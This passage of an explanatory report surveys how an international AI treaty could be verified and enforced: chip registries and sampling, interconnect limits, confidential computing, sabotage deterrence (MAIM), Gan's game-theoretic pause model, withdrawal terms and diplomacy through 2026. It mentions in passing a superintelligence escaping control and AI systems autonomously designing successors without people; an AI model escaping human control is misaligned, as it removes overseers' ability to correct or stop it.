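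*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests testing some verification methods on American export controls first. It lists video tours, in which an auditor tells a person on site where to point the camera, as relatively well established and somewhat less invasive than an in-person visit. Audits of the computing capacity that cloud companies rent out are newer. Using these methods now would give inspectors practice before a treaty depended on them.

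Counting chips doesn't show what they are being used for. Under a pause, people could keep using existing models, so inspectors would have to tell ordinary use from training. Power consumption offers some clues, since different kinds of work produce different patterns, but a government could disguise training as ordinary use. Inspectors could tell the two apart more reliably if they were able to see the code for a while and learn which power patterns go with which jobs.

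Scher and Thiergart prefer to limit the connections between groups of chips. In their example, 128 chips can exchange data quickly with one another but have only a very slow connection to anything else. The group can still run a model that answers customers' questions, because text is a small amount of data. Training a large model across many groups is much harder, because the groups have to keep exchanging changes to the model's weights.

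If a model has 100 billion weights and each change takes two bytes, one full exchange of changes is 200 gigabytes. Over a connection limited to a megabyte a second, which is enough for a great deal of text, the exchange would take more than two days, and conventional training needs many thousands of exchanges. Inspectors could enforce the limit by checking cables and network equipment, without seeing any code. The limit would not stop each group from training a small model by itself, or from running an existing model for a forbidden purpose.

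If no other check worked, inspectors could have the operator switch the chips off and check that they stayed off. Scher and colleagues include this in their draft for hardware whose use inspectors cannot verify. The method is reliable, but a country with thousands of idle chips would lose a lot of money and have a strong reason to object.

### Finding the chips

All of these inspections depend on knowing where the chips are. New chips are easier to track because so few companies can make them. Inspectors could watch TSMC and the three suppliers of the fast memory that AI chips need (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron). They would follow each chip from the factory, through testing and packaging, to a declared data centre, as with Belfield's registry. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes also requiring sellers to check who their customers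 are.

Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If 10,000 out of a million registered chips were missing from their registered locations, a random check of 300 would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. If only 100 were missing, inspectors would have to check about 30,000 for the same chance. This method would not detect chips that were never registered.

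Finding chips sold before the agreement would be harder. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but only 15% to specific buildings. Epoch AI looked only for large sites and used public sources, so governments could do better. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that about a million chips would remain unaccounted for even after a more thorough search. Many of these probably belong to small companies with nothing to hide.

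Satellites can help to find large data centres because of their cooling equipment. What they can see depends heavily on size:

| H100-equivalents on site | Approximate power | What is visible from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large cooling towers or water-cooled plant, unusual for a building of that size |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled equipment like that on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
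| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

In one test, a program that searched satellite images for data centres found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that this is weak evidence for an exact limit. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, but nobody had tried to disguise the buildings in the test. Koopmanschap and Barten think a government determined to hide 10,000 to 100,000 chips might succeed, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

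Electricity records have the same weakness. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts day and night. A power company would notice that, but some factories and hospitals draw as much. The United States alone has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines, some of which use up to 500 megawatts. A data centre that draws 0.1 megawatts would be hard to tell apart from millions of ordinary commercial customers. Inspectors could use the records to choose which buildings to visit, but they would still have to go inside to see what the electricity was used for.

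For these reasons, Scher and Thiergart would put more effort into tracking chips than into searching for secret data centres. Tracking works well for chips that have yet to be made, but helps much less with those that have already disappeared, such as chips smuggled into China.

### How accurate would the count have to be?

Suppose a country declares one million H100-equivalents and inspectors can account for 99% of that capacity. The remaining 1% equals 10,000 H100s. Some chips might be missing, or all of them might be present but inspectors can't tell what 1% of the capacity was used for.

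At half its rated speed, an H100 performs about 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so 10,000 of them perform 5 × 10¹⁸. They would reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the most that MIRI's draft allows for a new model, in a little over two days, and 10²⁶ FLOP in almost eight months.

An error that is tolerable under one treaty can therefore be disastrous under another. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which set an upper limit on training. MIRI's limit is the lowest, at 10²⁴ FLOP. Al Ramiah and colleagues set theirs at 10²⁵, and the campaigner Andrea Miotti and the physicist Anthony Aguirre each set theirs at 10²⁷. For each limit, the last column of the table gives the largest error at which a secret training run of that size still could not finish within a year.

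| Training limit | Time for 10,000 missing chips to reach it | Chips needed to reach it in a year | Largest tolerable error in a million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.3 days | 63 | 0.006% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 23 days | 630 | 0.06% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 7.6 months | 6,300 | 0.6% |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 6.3 years | 63,000 | 6% |

Inspectors could probably check compliance with a limit of 10²⁶ or 10²⁷ FLOP through good accounting. A limit of 10²⁴ would require them to account for all but about 60 chips in a million, which meters could hardly achieve. This helps to explain why Scher and colleagues want almost every chip in a monitored building, with inspectors present and restrictions on what the chips can do. A lower limit gives more protection against dangerous models but is much harder to check.

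The kind of error inspectors make also matters. If a million meters each had an independent random error of 1%, the errors would mostly cancel out, and the total would be wrong by only about 0.001%. But if the inspectors overestimated the power needed for honest work by 1%, the error would be the same for every chip, and more meters wouldn't help. A cheat who knew about the error could hide forbidden work by spreading it thinly across the whole data centre.

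The total number of chips matters too. One per cent of 20 million chips would be 200,000, enough to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in under 12 days if one organisation controlled them all. As the world's stock grows, inspectors would have to become more accurate to limit a cheat to the same amount of compute.

### Better algorithms and scattered training

Better training methods also make an error in counting chips more serious. If they cut the compute needed for a given result by two-thirds each year, after four years the example's 10,000 missing chips could match the result of today's 10²⁶ FLOP run in three days instead of almost eight months.

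Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest having experts regularly lower the compute limit. The experts would give models a broad set of tests and reduce the limit whenever a model reached a given score with less compute than before. The tests would only have to measure how much more developers could do with the same compute, not identify every danger. But with each reduction, inspectors would have to look for smaller groups of chips, which are much harder to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail sooner than factory controls or the monitoring of known sites.

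Developers can also spread one training run across many buildings. Ten sites with 1,000 chips each have the same capacity as one site with 10,000, but each small site would use only about a megawatt and could pass for an ordinary commercial building. Scher and Thiergart warn that inspectors may therefore have to monitor fairly small data centres. The slow connections they propose would prevent this at sites that inspectors control, but not in a secret network. Its operators would have to move a lot of data between sites or use methods that need less communication, which may make training less efficient. More sites would also need more staff, who might report the network.

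Baker and colleagues conclude that inspections probably cannot keep a given level of AI ability out of reach indefinitely. They see verification as a way to watch the most advanced systems while governments prepare defences against abilities that will later spread. A halt lasting decades, like the one in MIRI's draft, would also require checks on research.

### Why bans on research are harder to check

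Researchers can develop many useful ideas with very little equipment. Scher cites a study of the innovations behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and China's DeepSeek-V3. About half of those innovations were developed with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. Eight is half the number that MIRI's draft would let anyone own without monitoring, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. People can also share ideas by email or carry them in memory.

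A secret laboratory would eventually want more chips for larger tests of its ideas, because ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones. If it tried to use a declared data centre, inspectors could spot a new method in its training code. Scher considers this one of the most valuable checks, though it would not stop the laboratory from using the method on its own hidden chips.

Scher lists 28 possible measures. For finding secret projects, he emphasises whistleblowers and intelligence services most. An American programme for reporting financial crime pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties the government collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty body could copy this and offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Inspectors could also obtain search warrants from an international judge, or run sting operations, pretending to recruit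 researchers for an illegal project.

Known AI companies would have to accept a lot of supervision. AI programs could search their code for forbidden work and alert a person only when they found something suspicious. Inspectors could also work inside the companies full-time, as federal regulators have done at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. *Article IX* of the treaty text on the *If Anyone Builds It* book website provides for such auditors in selected organisations. Periodic tests might show that a company's models had improved more than the rules should allow. But nobody can predict precisely how capable a model ought to be, so an unexpected improvement would only be a reason to investigate.

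Scher guesses informally that a ban with serious penalties would cut work on frontier AI to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, because investors would leave and most companies and researchers obey the law. He calls the figure speculative. The estimate seems more plausible for open commercial research than for a secret government programme, which would not depend on private investors or risk prosecution by its own government.

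Automated AI research would make compliance much harder to check. At present a secret project needs both chips and scarce experts, and inspectors can look for either. Once AI systems can do most of the research, the project will need only chips and a copy of a capable model. Inspectors would then have fewer people to interview and would have to rely more on finding hidden chips, which is difficult. If governments want limits on AI research, this is a strong reason to agree on them before then.

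The measures could also do harm. Software that records everything a researcher does could help a government find political opponents, and an official who misunderstood a project could stop harmless work. Inspectors who count chips in a warehouse threaten people's freedom much less.

### Proving compliance without giving away secrets

A country may refuse inspections even if it intends to keep its promises. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this is a general problem in arms control. Inspectors need to see enough to detect cheating, but what they see may also help their government plan an attack or catch up. If any access sufficient to prove compliance would also endanger the inspected country, the two sides will not agree, even though both would prefer mutual restraint.

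In the assurance game, a mutual halt is worth 10 to each country and a mutual race is worth 1. If revealing secrets to inspectors reduced the value of the halt to a country by more than 9, that country would prefer the race.

The risk that inspections will leak secrets is severe for AI because the evidence inspectors need is often a company's most valuable asset. To repeat part of a training run, they need the code, data and weights, and a rival that copied the weights would have the model itself. The locations of data centres are less sensitive, although a list of them could help an enemy choose targets. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were.

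Cryptographers have worked for decades on ways to prove facts about private data without revealing it. An article in Lawfare explains how one country could run an agreed program on its data and use these methods to prove to another that the answer is genuine. The program could, for example, check that a training run stayed below the limit and report only "yes" or "no". Each answer carries one bit, while a model with 100 billion two-byte weights contains 1.6 trillion bits, so even a thousand answers would reveal almost nothing about the weights.

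Baker and colleagues describe two ways to do this. One is confidential computing, in which security features on a chip keep the data hidden while an approved program runs. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried it in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy technology. But a government could not rely on it if the other side might have built a secret weakness into the chip.

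The other is a small computing cluster that both countries guard. The inspectors' side supplies the machines and makes sure nobody interferes with the tests. The inspected side controls the surrounding building and limits what information can leave. This arrangement depends less on perfect chips than on guards and walls, which governments understand well. It would still need careful engineering, since a device might leak data through its power cables or radio signals.

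The countries would also have to decide how much to reveal about the tests. If the inspected country can read the whole test program, it can check that the program isn't spying, but it can also look for ways to cheat. Keeping the program secret makes cheating harder but gives the country less reason to trust it. Baker and colleagues suggest publishing some of the methods and keeping others secret. AI auditors might help in future, because inspectors could erase the AI's memory after each visit, but both sides would first have to trust the AI.

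These techniques protect secrets best when the question is narrow, such as how many operations a training run used. Deciding whether a model is safe often takes open-ended investigation, and each new question could reveal a little more secret information. They therefore suit compute limits better than treaties that require a full judgement of safety.

### Pilots and funding in 2026

Engineers have begun to build some of the missing equipment. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot system that the hardware company is building to repeat AI calculations and check the results. It also describes work by another company, Lucid Computing. Such a prototype can show that the method works when the operator cooperates, but it has not been tested against a government that has years to prepare and controls its own chip factories. Baker and colleagues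 recommend that leading security experts try to break any system before governments install it.

IFP, an American think tank, has proposed a consortium led jointly by industry and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The consortium would give researchers hardware to experiment on, offer prizes and build one data centre whose activities outsiders could fully verify. IFP also wants research programmes at two government agencies, DARPA and the National Science Foundation. The data centre would be particularly useful because it would show how much the checks slow down normal business and how often they raise false alarms.

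Little funding is known to be available for a system meant to withstand the world's most capable governments. Baker and colleagues report that funders gave $4.1 million in 2024 for secure devices that would sit beside AI chips and monitor them, and that another $2 million to $10 million was expected for related hardware after a 2025 announcement. The 2024 grants would buy about 130 H100 AI chips. Scher and Thiergart thought one version of the device could be ready for existing chips in under two years, but manufacturers would then have to produce and install it in very large numbers.

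Researchers are scarce as well, especially in China. Naci Cankaya, in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, calls the field tiny and finds essentially no community in mainland China working on verification for AI treaties. Chinese scholars helped write Shih and colleagues' November 2026 paper on how the United States and China could check each other, so there is at least some interest. If American companies develop all the equipment, Chinese officials will have good reason to suspect it does more than monitor compliance, and they may want years to take it apart before they let anyone install it.

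## What would stop a country from cheating or leaving?

Inspectors who find a hidden data centre can report it but can't close it, so other governments have to decide what to do. The table lists their options from mildest to most severe and shows where each one appears in MIRI's draft treaty.

| Response | Place in MIRI's draft | When it is likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of benefits | Only members may own large groups of AI chips | The country wants superintelligence more than it wants the benefits |
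| Chip export controls | Members normally refuse to sell chips to non-members | The country has enough chips or makes its own |
| Sanctions | The council can call for them after finding a violation | A great power protects the offender |
| Resumed development by the other side | Not included | The race is too dangerous to restart |
| Sabotage | Any member may use it on credible evidence of work towards superintelligence | The project is well protected, or its owner rebuilds |
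| Force | The same conditions, as a last resort | The offender has nuclear weapons |

### Trade penalties and sanctions

Losing the benefits of membership would matter most to countries that want to use AI rather than build superintelligence. Under MIRI's draft, by Scher and colleagues, a technical body would approve most chip sales between members and refuse most sales to anyone else. The US–Chinese council would have to approve each sale of chipmaking equipment, even to a member, because a country could join, build its own chip industry and then leave.

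Members would also need permission to sell non-members any other chip made with 28-nanometre or finer technology. That technology is more than a decade old, and carmakers and electronics companies depend on it, so a refusal could damage a country's whole economy. But the damage would be slow, and a country that already had enough AI chips could finish a training run long before it felt the effects.

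Sanctions helped bring Iran to the negotiating table, but they depend on powerful governments agreeing to impose them. Wasil gives the example of Syria, which broke the Chemical Weapons Convention. In 2021 the organisation that oversees the convention suspended Syria's privileges, but Russia's support for Syria blocked harsher measures in the UN Security Council. In 2024 the United States determined that Russia had used chemical weapons against Ukrainian troops and imposed sanctions, but the organisation opened no official investigation.

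Under MIRI's draft, a member that suspected a violation would first ask for an explanation. The accused country would have 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer it. That is fast for diplomacy, but a training run on 10,000 hidden H100s could exceed the draft's limit in less than half that time.

If the council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, make the country give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend an attack. But the United States and China would both have to agree to every such decision, so each could block a finding against itself. The council could therefore punish a smaller country much more easily than either of its own members.

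### When MIRI's draft allows an attack

A member could take what the draft calls "protective actions" without the council's permission if it had credible evidence that someone was building superintelligence or was about to start. These include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. Except in an emergency, the member would have to try other measures first, such as trade restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council.

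The draft also limits what an attacker may do:

- The attack must be necessary and proportionate, and must limit harm to civilians where practical.
- The attacker must publish a statement naming its targets and saying what would make it stop.
- It may not annex territory or use the attack to overthrow a government.
- The council reviews the attack afterwards and can penalise a country that abused its powers.

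In return, other members promise not to retaliate against an attack that meets these conditions. Many treaties leave the threat of force unstated, but Scher and colleagues spell it out because they think the agreement depends on it, and because written conditions might prevent abuse.

The promise not to retaliate is unreliable. A non-member would not have made it, and a nuclear-armed member might break it once missiles were falling on its territory. The legal basis for an attack is also open to dispute. The draft cites the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and training an AI model is not obviously one. Since the council works by consensus, the United States or China could also block any criticism of its own attack.

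### Deterrence without a treaty

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think that rivals could restrain each other by threatening to sabotage AI projects, even without a signed agreement. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, calls the arrangement "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

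Katzke and Futerman expect governments to see a rival's superintelligence project as a threat to their survival and to want to stop it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that governments probably could stop one at present, because large data centres give off too much heat to hide easily underground, most AI companies have weak security, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. A government that expected rivals to wreck its project would have less reason to start it.

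The attacks would escalate. A rival might begin with covert sabotage, such as corrupting a model during training, then move to open cyberattacks and bomb data centres only as a last resort. Hendrycks and colleagues most want to deter fully autonomous AI research, in which large numbers of AI systems design their successors without people. They want governments to discuss in advance which activities would provoke which response.

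Unlike nuclear deterrence, which relies on the threat of revenge after an attack, MAIM relies on the threat of stopping a project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore think MAIM could work even if the country whose project was stopped never found out who was responsible. They hope it would keep countries from rushing to build superintelligence for some years, until governments could set up something more stable.

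### Would threats of sabotage work?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja quote them as arguing that a country that halts its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so a country may as well carry on with its project.

The threat of sabotage deters a determined country only if the country would lose more than the project itself. Suppose dominance is worth 10 to a country, its data centres are worth 1, and sabotage has a 90% chance of success. Trying for dominance is then worth 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.1 on average, slightly better than stopping. If sabotage also led to sanctions or other losses worth 4, trying would be worth −3.5.

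Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even if it doesn't stop the project. The country would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and if it ignored repeated warnings, others would know it was dangerous. This is a good argument that sabotage can slow a rival. But Iran continued its nuclear programme after a cyberattack by the United States and Israel reportedly destroyed many of its centrifuges in 2010.

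Rivals would also have to know when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that nations would find it harder to observe one another's progress than MAIM's supporters admit. A government that saw too little might miss a real danger or attack a harmless project. *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, a forum post, argues that MAIM makes miscalculation more likely and never settles into a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy.

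Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race itself and would exist without MAIM. That is partly true, since governments might well consider sabotage even if no one recommended it, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests that mutual sabotage threats may be the default. But a policy of acting on estimates of a rival's progress makes errors in those estimates more dangerous.

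Speed is another problem. David Abecassis, a co-author of MIRI's draft, argues that autonomous AI research could produce superintelligence in days or weeks, too quickly for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months or years, and that governments could respond to an earlier warning sign if necessary. Plan A estimates about two months from expert-level AI to superintelligence, which would leave time for an attack but not for long arguments about whether to launch one.

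In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney dispute the case for MAIM more broadly. They question whether one country could get far enough ahead to dominate, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that autonomous research could turn a small lead into a huge one. Their underlying disagreement is about how fast AI could improve itself, which nobody has yet observed.

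Even if MAIM worked at first, it might not last. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that better surveillance and security could make covert sabotage impossible. That would leave only the threat of a missile attack, which would be far more likely to start a war. For this reason, Hendrycks and Khoja want countries to avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that rivals see it as a major escalation. But the same protection keeps criminals and spies from stealing model weights.

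Two of the critics at RAND have since helped develop alternatives that rely on resilience. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* favours mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience over threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) proposes deterring conflict by making the AI ecosystem more resilient. A government that expected to survive a rival's breakthrough would have less reason to attack first. This strategy makes sense if the breakthrough gives a large but limited advantage, though it would help little if a superintelligence escaped control.

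MAIM also differs from a treaty because each government decides alone what to tolerate, so other countries have to guess. A treaty can set a limit such as 10²⁴ FLOP, which gives countries that stay below it some assurance that others will leave them alone. But a treaty against superintelligence also needs a way to stop violations, and MIRI's draft relies on much the same threat of sabotage as MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja see deterrence as a route to a treaty, because countries that can already threaten each other's projects might accept inspections to avoid mistakes.

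### Gan's model of a pause

A milder deterrent is the threat to resume development. If one side cheats, the other restarts its own programme before the cheater can gain a decisive lead. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (November 2026), the economist Li Gan studies whether this threat could sustain a pause.

The model has a leader and a follower six months behind. They agree to stop making AI more capable for 36 months while continuing safety research. At first, the follower would get about 81% of its progress by copying the leader and the rest from its own research. If it cheated while the leader stood still, it would have less to copy as it caught up, so it would need 12 months to close the six-month gap.

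But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and their compute doubles every six months. A follower that began cheating after one year would catch up in 8.61 months, while one that began after two years would need only 5.74 months. The longer the pause lasts, the less time the leader has to respond, even though neither country has built a better model.

Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. If one country cheats and gets away with it, it receives 3.2 and the country still pausing receives 0.6. Without monitoring, both would race, as in a prisoner's dilemma. For the pause to hold, monitoring has to meet two conditions.

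Monitoring must make cheating unattractive. A country that cheats gets a payoff of 1 if the other side finds out in time and 3.2 if it doesn't. With a 32% chance of detection, cheating is worth 2.5 on average, the same as keeping the agreement. Surprisingly modest monitoring, with a chance of detection above 32%, could therefore deter a country that cared only about these payoffs.

Monitoring must also cost each country no more than it gains from the pause, which is 2.5 − 1 = 1.5. If inspectors detect cheating at an average rate of *m* times a month, their chance of detecting it within a response window of *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). If the window halves, *m* has to double to keep that chance the same, which doubles the cost of monitoring.

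| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Cost of enough monitoring | Does the pause hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 1.46 | Yes |
| 18.9 | 6.89 months | 1.50 | Only just |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 1.80 | No |

After month 18.9, the necessary monitoring costs more than the pause is worth to either country. Cooperation fails even if nobody has cheated.

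### What drives Gan's result?

These dates come from illustrative assumptions and are not estimates of how long a real treaty would last. Gan says the assumptions about how much the countries value survival and control are not based on evidence. The next table shows how far the last workable month moves when one assumption changes.

| Assumption | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
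| Main example | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same amount of safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The leader would win 60% of the control in a race, not half | 2.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and copies nothing | Never |
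| Unrestricted development would take 36 months, not 18 | 19.1 |

With cheaper monitoring, cooperation could last until month 31.8 of the 36-month pause. After that, too little time remains for a country that cheated to catch up before the pause ends, and this part of the model no longer applies. Matched safety research also helps by making the pause safer, so each country gains more by keeping it and will pay more for inspections.

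Among the inputs that Gan varies one at a time, the cost of monitoring and the growth of compute matter most. This supports the research on cheaper verification and the limit on chip production already in MIRI's draft. It also matters how closely matched the countries are. If the follower has as much compute as the leader and relies on its own research, it can catch up 4.4 months from the start. The main example may therefore be too optimistic for two countries with similar resources.

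The result also depends on what counts as a decisive lead. Gan assumes the leader loses its strategic position once the follower overtakes the leader's paused models. In the example, however, the leader could wait until the pause ended, restart and still be first to build AI that outperforms top human experts. If only being first to that level mattered, the follower would gain little by cheating.

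The threat to restart also has to be believable. In the main example, the leader gets a payoff of 1 from restarting and 0.6 from waiting, but this assumes that a race has a 40% chance of ending in catastrophe. In the scenario on which Gan bases the rest of the model, the chance is 80%. The leader would then rather let its rival pull ahead than race, so its threat would not deter the rival. The threat becomes believable after 6.1 months of safety research, but cooperation can then last only until month 10.4. A more dangerous race gives both countries more to gain from a pause, but makes it harder to enforce the pause by threatening to race.

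A pause that holds in this model may also be far from safe. With a 32% chance of timely detection, a country that cheated would succeed 68% of the time. Reducing that to 10% at the start of the pause would require monitoring that cost each country about 5.2, more than three times what it gains. Governments that feared extinction would presumably value the pause more, so Gan's numbers would have to change.

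### Leaving the agreement

A country can also leave openly. Most arms-control treaties let a member withdraw if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, and the member itself decides whether they do. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) requires three months' notice. North Korea gave notice in 1993 but suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. When it left in 2003, it claimed it had to wait only one more day. UN sanctions after its 2006 nuclear test did not end its weapons programme.

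A country can stop complying with part of a treaty without leaving it, as Russia did in February 2023 when it suspended its participation in New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. The treaty had no provision for suspension, and the United States called the move legally invalid. Russia refused inspections and stopped exchanging data, but said it would keep to the limits on weapons. The United States could still count missile silos from space. If a country did the same under an AI treaty, its rival would find it much harder to check from space whether it was keeping to the limits.

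A treaty between two powers can also end when one of them leaves. The United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of breaking it. In 2025 Russia said it would no longer observe the treaty's limits either.

MIRI's draft would make leaving much harder. A country would have to give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that year it would have to hand over or disable its large groups of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment. Members could still attack it after it left if they had credible evidence that it was working towards superintelligence.

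Scher and colleagues admit they found no real precedent for these terms. A small country might accept them, but a government that left because it thought its survival was at stake would hardly give up its best computers first. Nobody could force the United States or China to do so without risking a major war.

They therefore mention some stronger options. The United States and China could install switches in each other's data centres that would let either permanently shut down the other's chips. New chips could need licences that several countries had to keep renewing, much like the certificates Belfield describes. Countries could also put important data centres on neutral territory, where others could seize them. All three would make it harder to leave an agreement with a large stock of working chips, but they would also let a rival cripple the economy of a country that had kept every promise.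 Governments would therefore need great confidence in the controls.

### Countries that never join

India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT, and all three acquired nuclear weapons. Most people consider the treaty a partial success because it limited the number of nuclear-armed countries. Scher and colleagues argue that a similar result would not be good enough for an AI agreement, because a single uncontrolled superintelligence anywhere would endanger everyone.

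The main incentive on offer is access to chips, which non-members would mostly lose. Non-members could still rent computing capacity in member countries, where inspectors would monitor its use, although members could ban such rentals too. This would give most countries a good reason to join. It would do less to persuade a country that had already bought or smuggled a few hundred H100s, which would be more than enough to exceed MIRI's training limit within a year.

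Non-members could also attract companies and researchers who wanted to escape the rules. MIRI's draft forbids members to fund, host or otherwise help banned research, so a company could not keep its headquarters in the United States and move only the forbidden work abroad. But researchers could still emigrate and take their knowledge with them.

The hardest case would be a nuclear-armed country that stayed outside. Members could refuse to sell it chips, but bombing its data centres might start the kind of war the agreement was meant to prevent. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. Such a country may care less about the right to train AI than about protection from other countries' AI. Members could offer it a role in the inspections, so it could see for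 itself that the leading powers had stopped.

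## What have governments agreed so far?

As of early December 2026, no government has accepted an international limit on how capable its country's AI may become, and no international inspector has the right to enter an AI company. Governments have signed declarations and created two UN bodies, and the United States and China have begun talking about AI again. Of what governments have agreed so far, only the Council of Europe's convention and the EU's AI Act have legal force.

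### The AI summits

The summits began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. They recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and promised to work together to understand the danger, but they agreed no rules for developers. The most lasting result was a decision to commission what became the *International AI Safety Report*. China's signature still matters because the two leading AI powers have rarely endorsed the same text about catastrophic risk.

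At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish the level of risk they considered intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. As written, this promise is the closest the summits have come to a pause, but each company judges for itself whether a model's risks have reached that level. The governments' main contribution was to plan the network of safety institutes, which China has not joined.

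The declarations from the next two summits had more signatories than Bletchley's but dealt less directly with the catastrophes that the stricter proposals are meant to prevent. In Paris in February 2025, about sixty countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused to sign. In Delhi a year later, more than eighty countries, including both the United States and China, endorsed a voluntary declaration that was mostly about spreading the benefits of AI.

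### The United Nations

In August 2025 a UN General Assembly resolution created two bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has forty experts, who serve as individuals rather than represent their governments. Each year they summarise the evidence on AI's capabilities, benefits and risks. They may inform policy but not prescribe it, and they may not cover military AI. The other body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a yearly meeting where governments discuss the subject with companies, scientists and campaigners. The resolution scheduled the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. The co-chairs summarise each meeting, so governments don't have to negotiate a text or commit to anything.

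The General Assembly created both bodies without a vote, but in February 2026 the United States opposed the appointment of the panel's members, which passed by 117 votes to 2. The panel can do its work without American support because it has no power over companies. An inspectorate without American support would be useless, because most of the chips it would need to count are in the United States.

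China wants the UN to lead on governing AI. On 28 September 2026 a reporter asked its foreign ministry whether talks with the United States would be a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide. According to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), the spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that the UN should be the "main channel", though China was also willing to keep talking to Washington. China gives up little by taking this position at present, because neither UN body can inspect a Chinese company or tell it to stop a training run.

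The Security Council can bind every UN member, but its briefings and debates do not bind anyone. It held its first meeting on AI in July 2023. On 23 September 2026, according to the Associated Press, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei told the Council about the dangers of the technology their companies are building. In November the Council held an open debate on settling disputes during rapid technological change. El Balad's *الصين* reports that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned there against stretching the idea of national security and putting up technological barriers, presumably a reference to American chip controls.

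### Talks between Biden and Xi

In November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley summit, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, and agreed that their governments should talk about the risks of AI.

US and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 for the first talks on AI between their governments. Each side published its own account afterwards. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes the meeting as more like "setting up the table" than an attempt at quick results. Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* reports that the two governments agreed later that year to arrange a second round. They did not hold one before Biden left office.

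In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House included this in its written account of the meeting. Neither country can check whether the other keeps the promise, because that would mean inspecting its nuclear command system. The understanding was probably easy to accept, since neither leader had much reason to hand that decision to a machine. It does not restrict what anyone may build, but it rules out a particular use of AI, which the summit declarations did not do.

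### The incidents of 2026

The talks resumed under Donald Trump, who visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. His visit was the first to China by an American president in nine years (Fudan University, 2026). The following week Guo confirmed that the two leaders had "agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on artificial intelligence" (The Standard, *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*).

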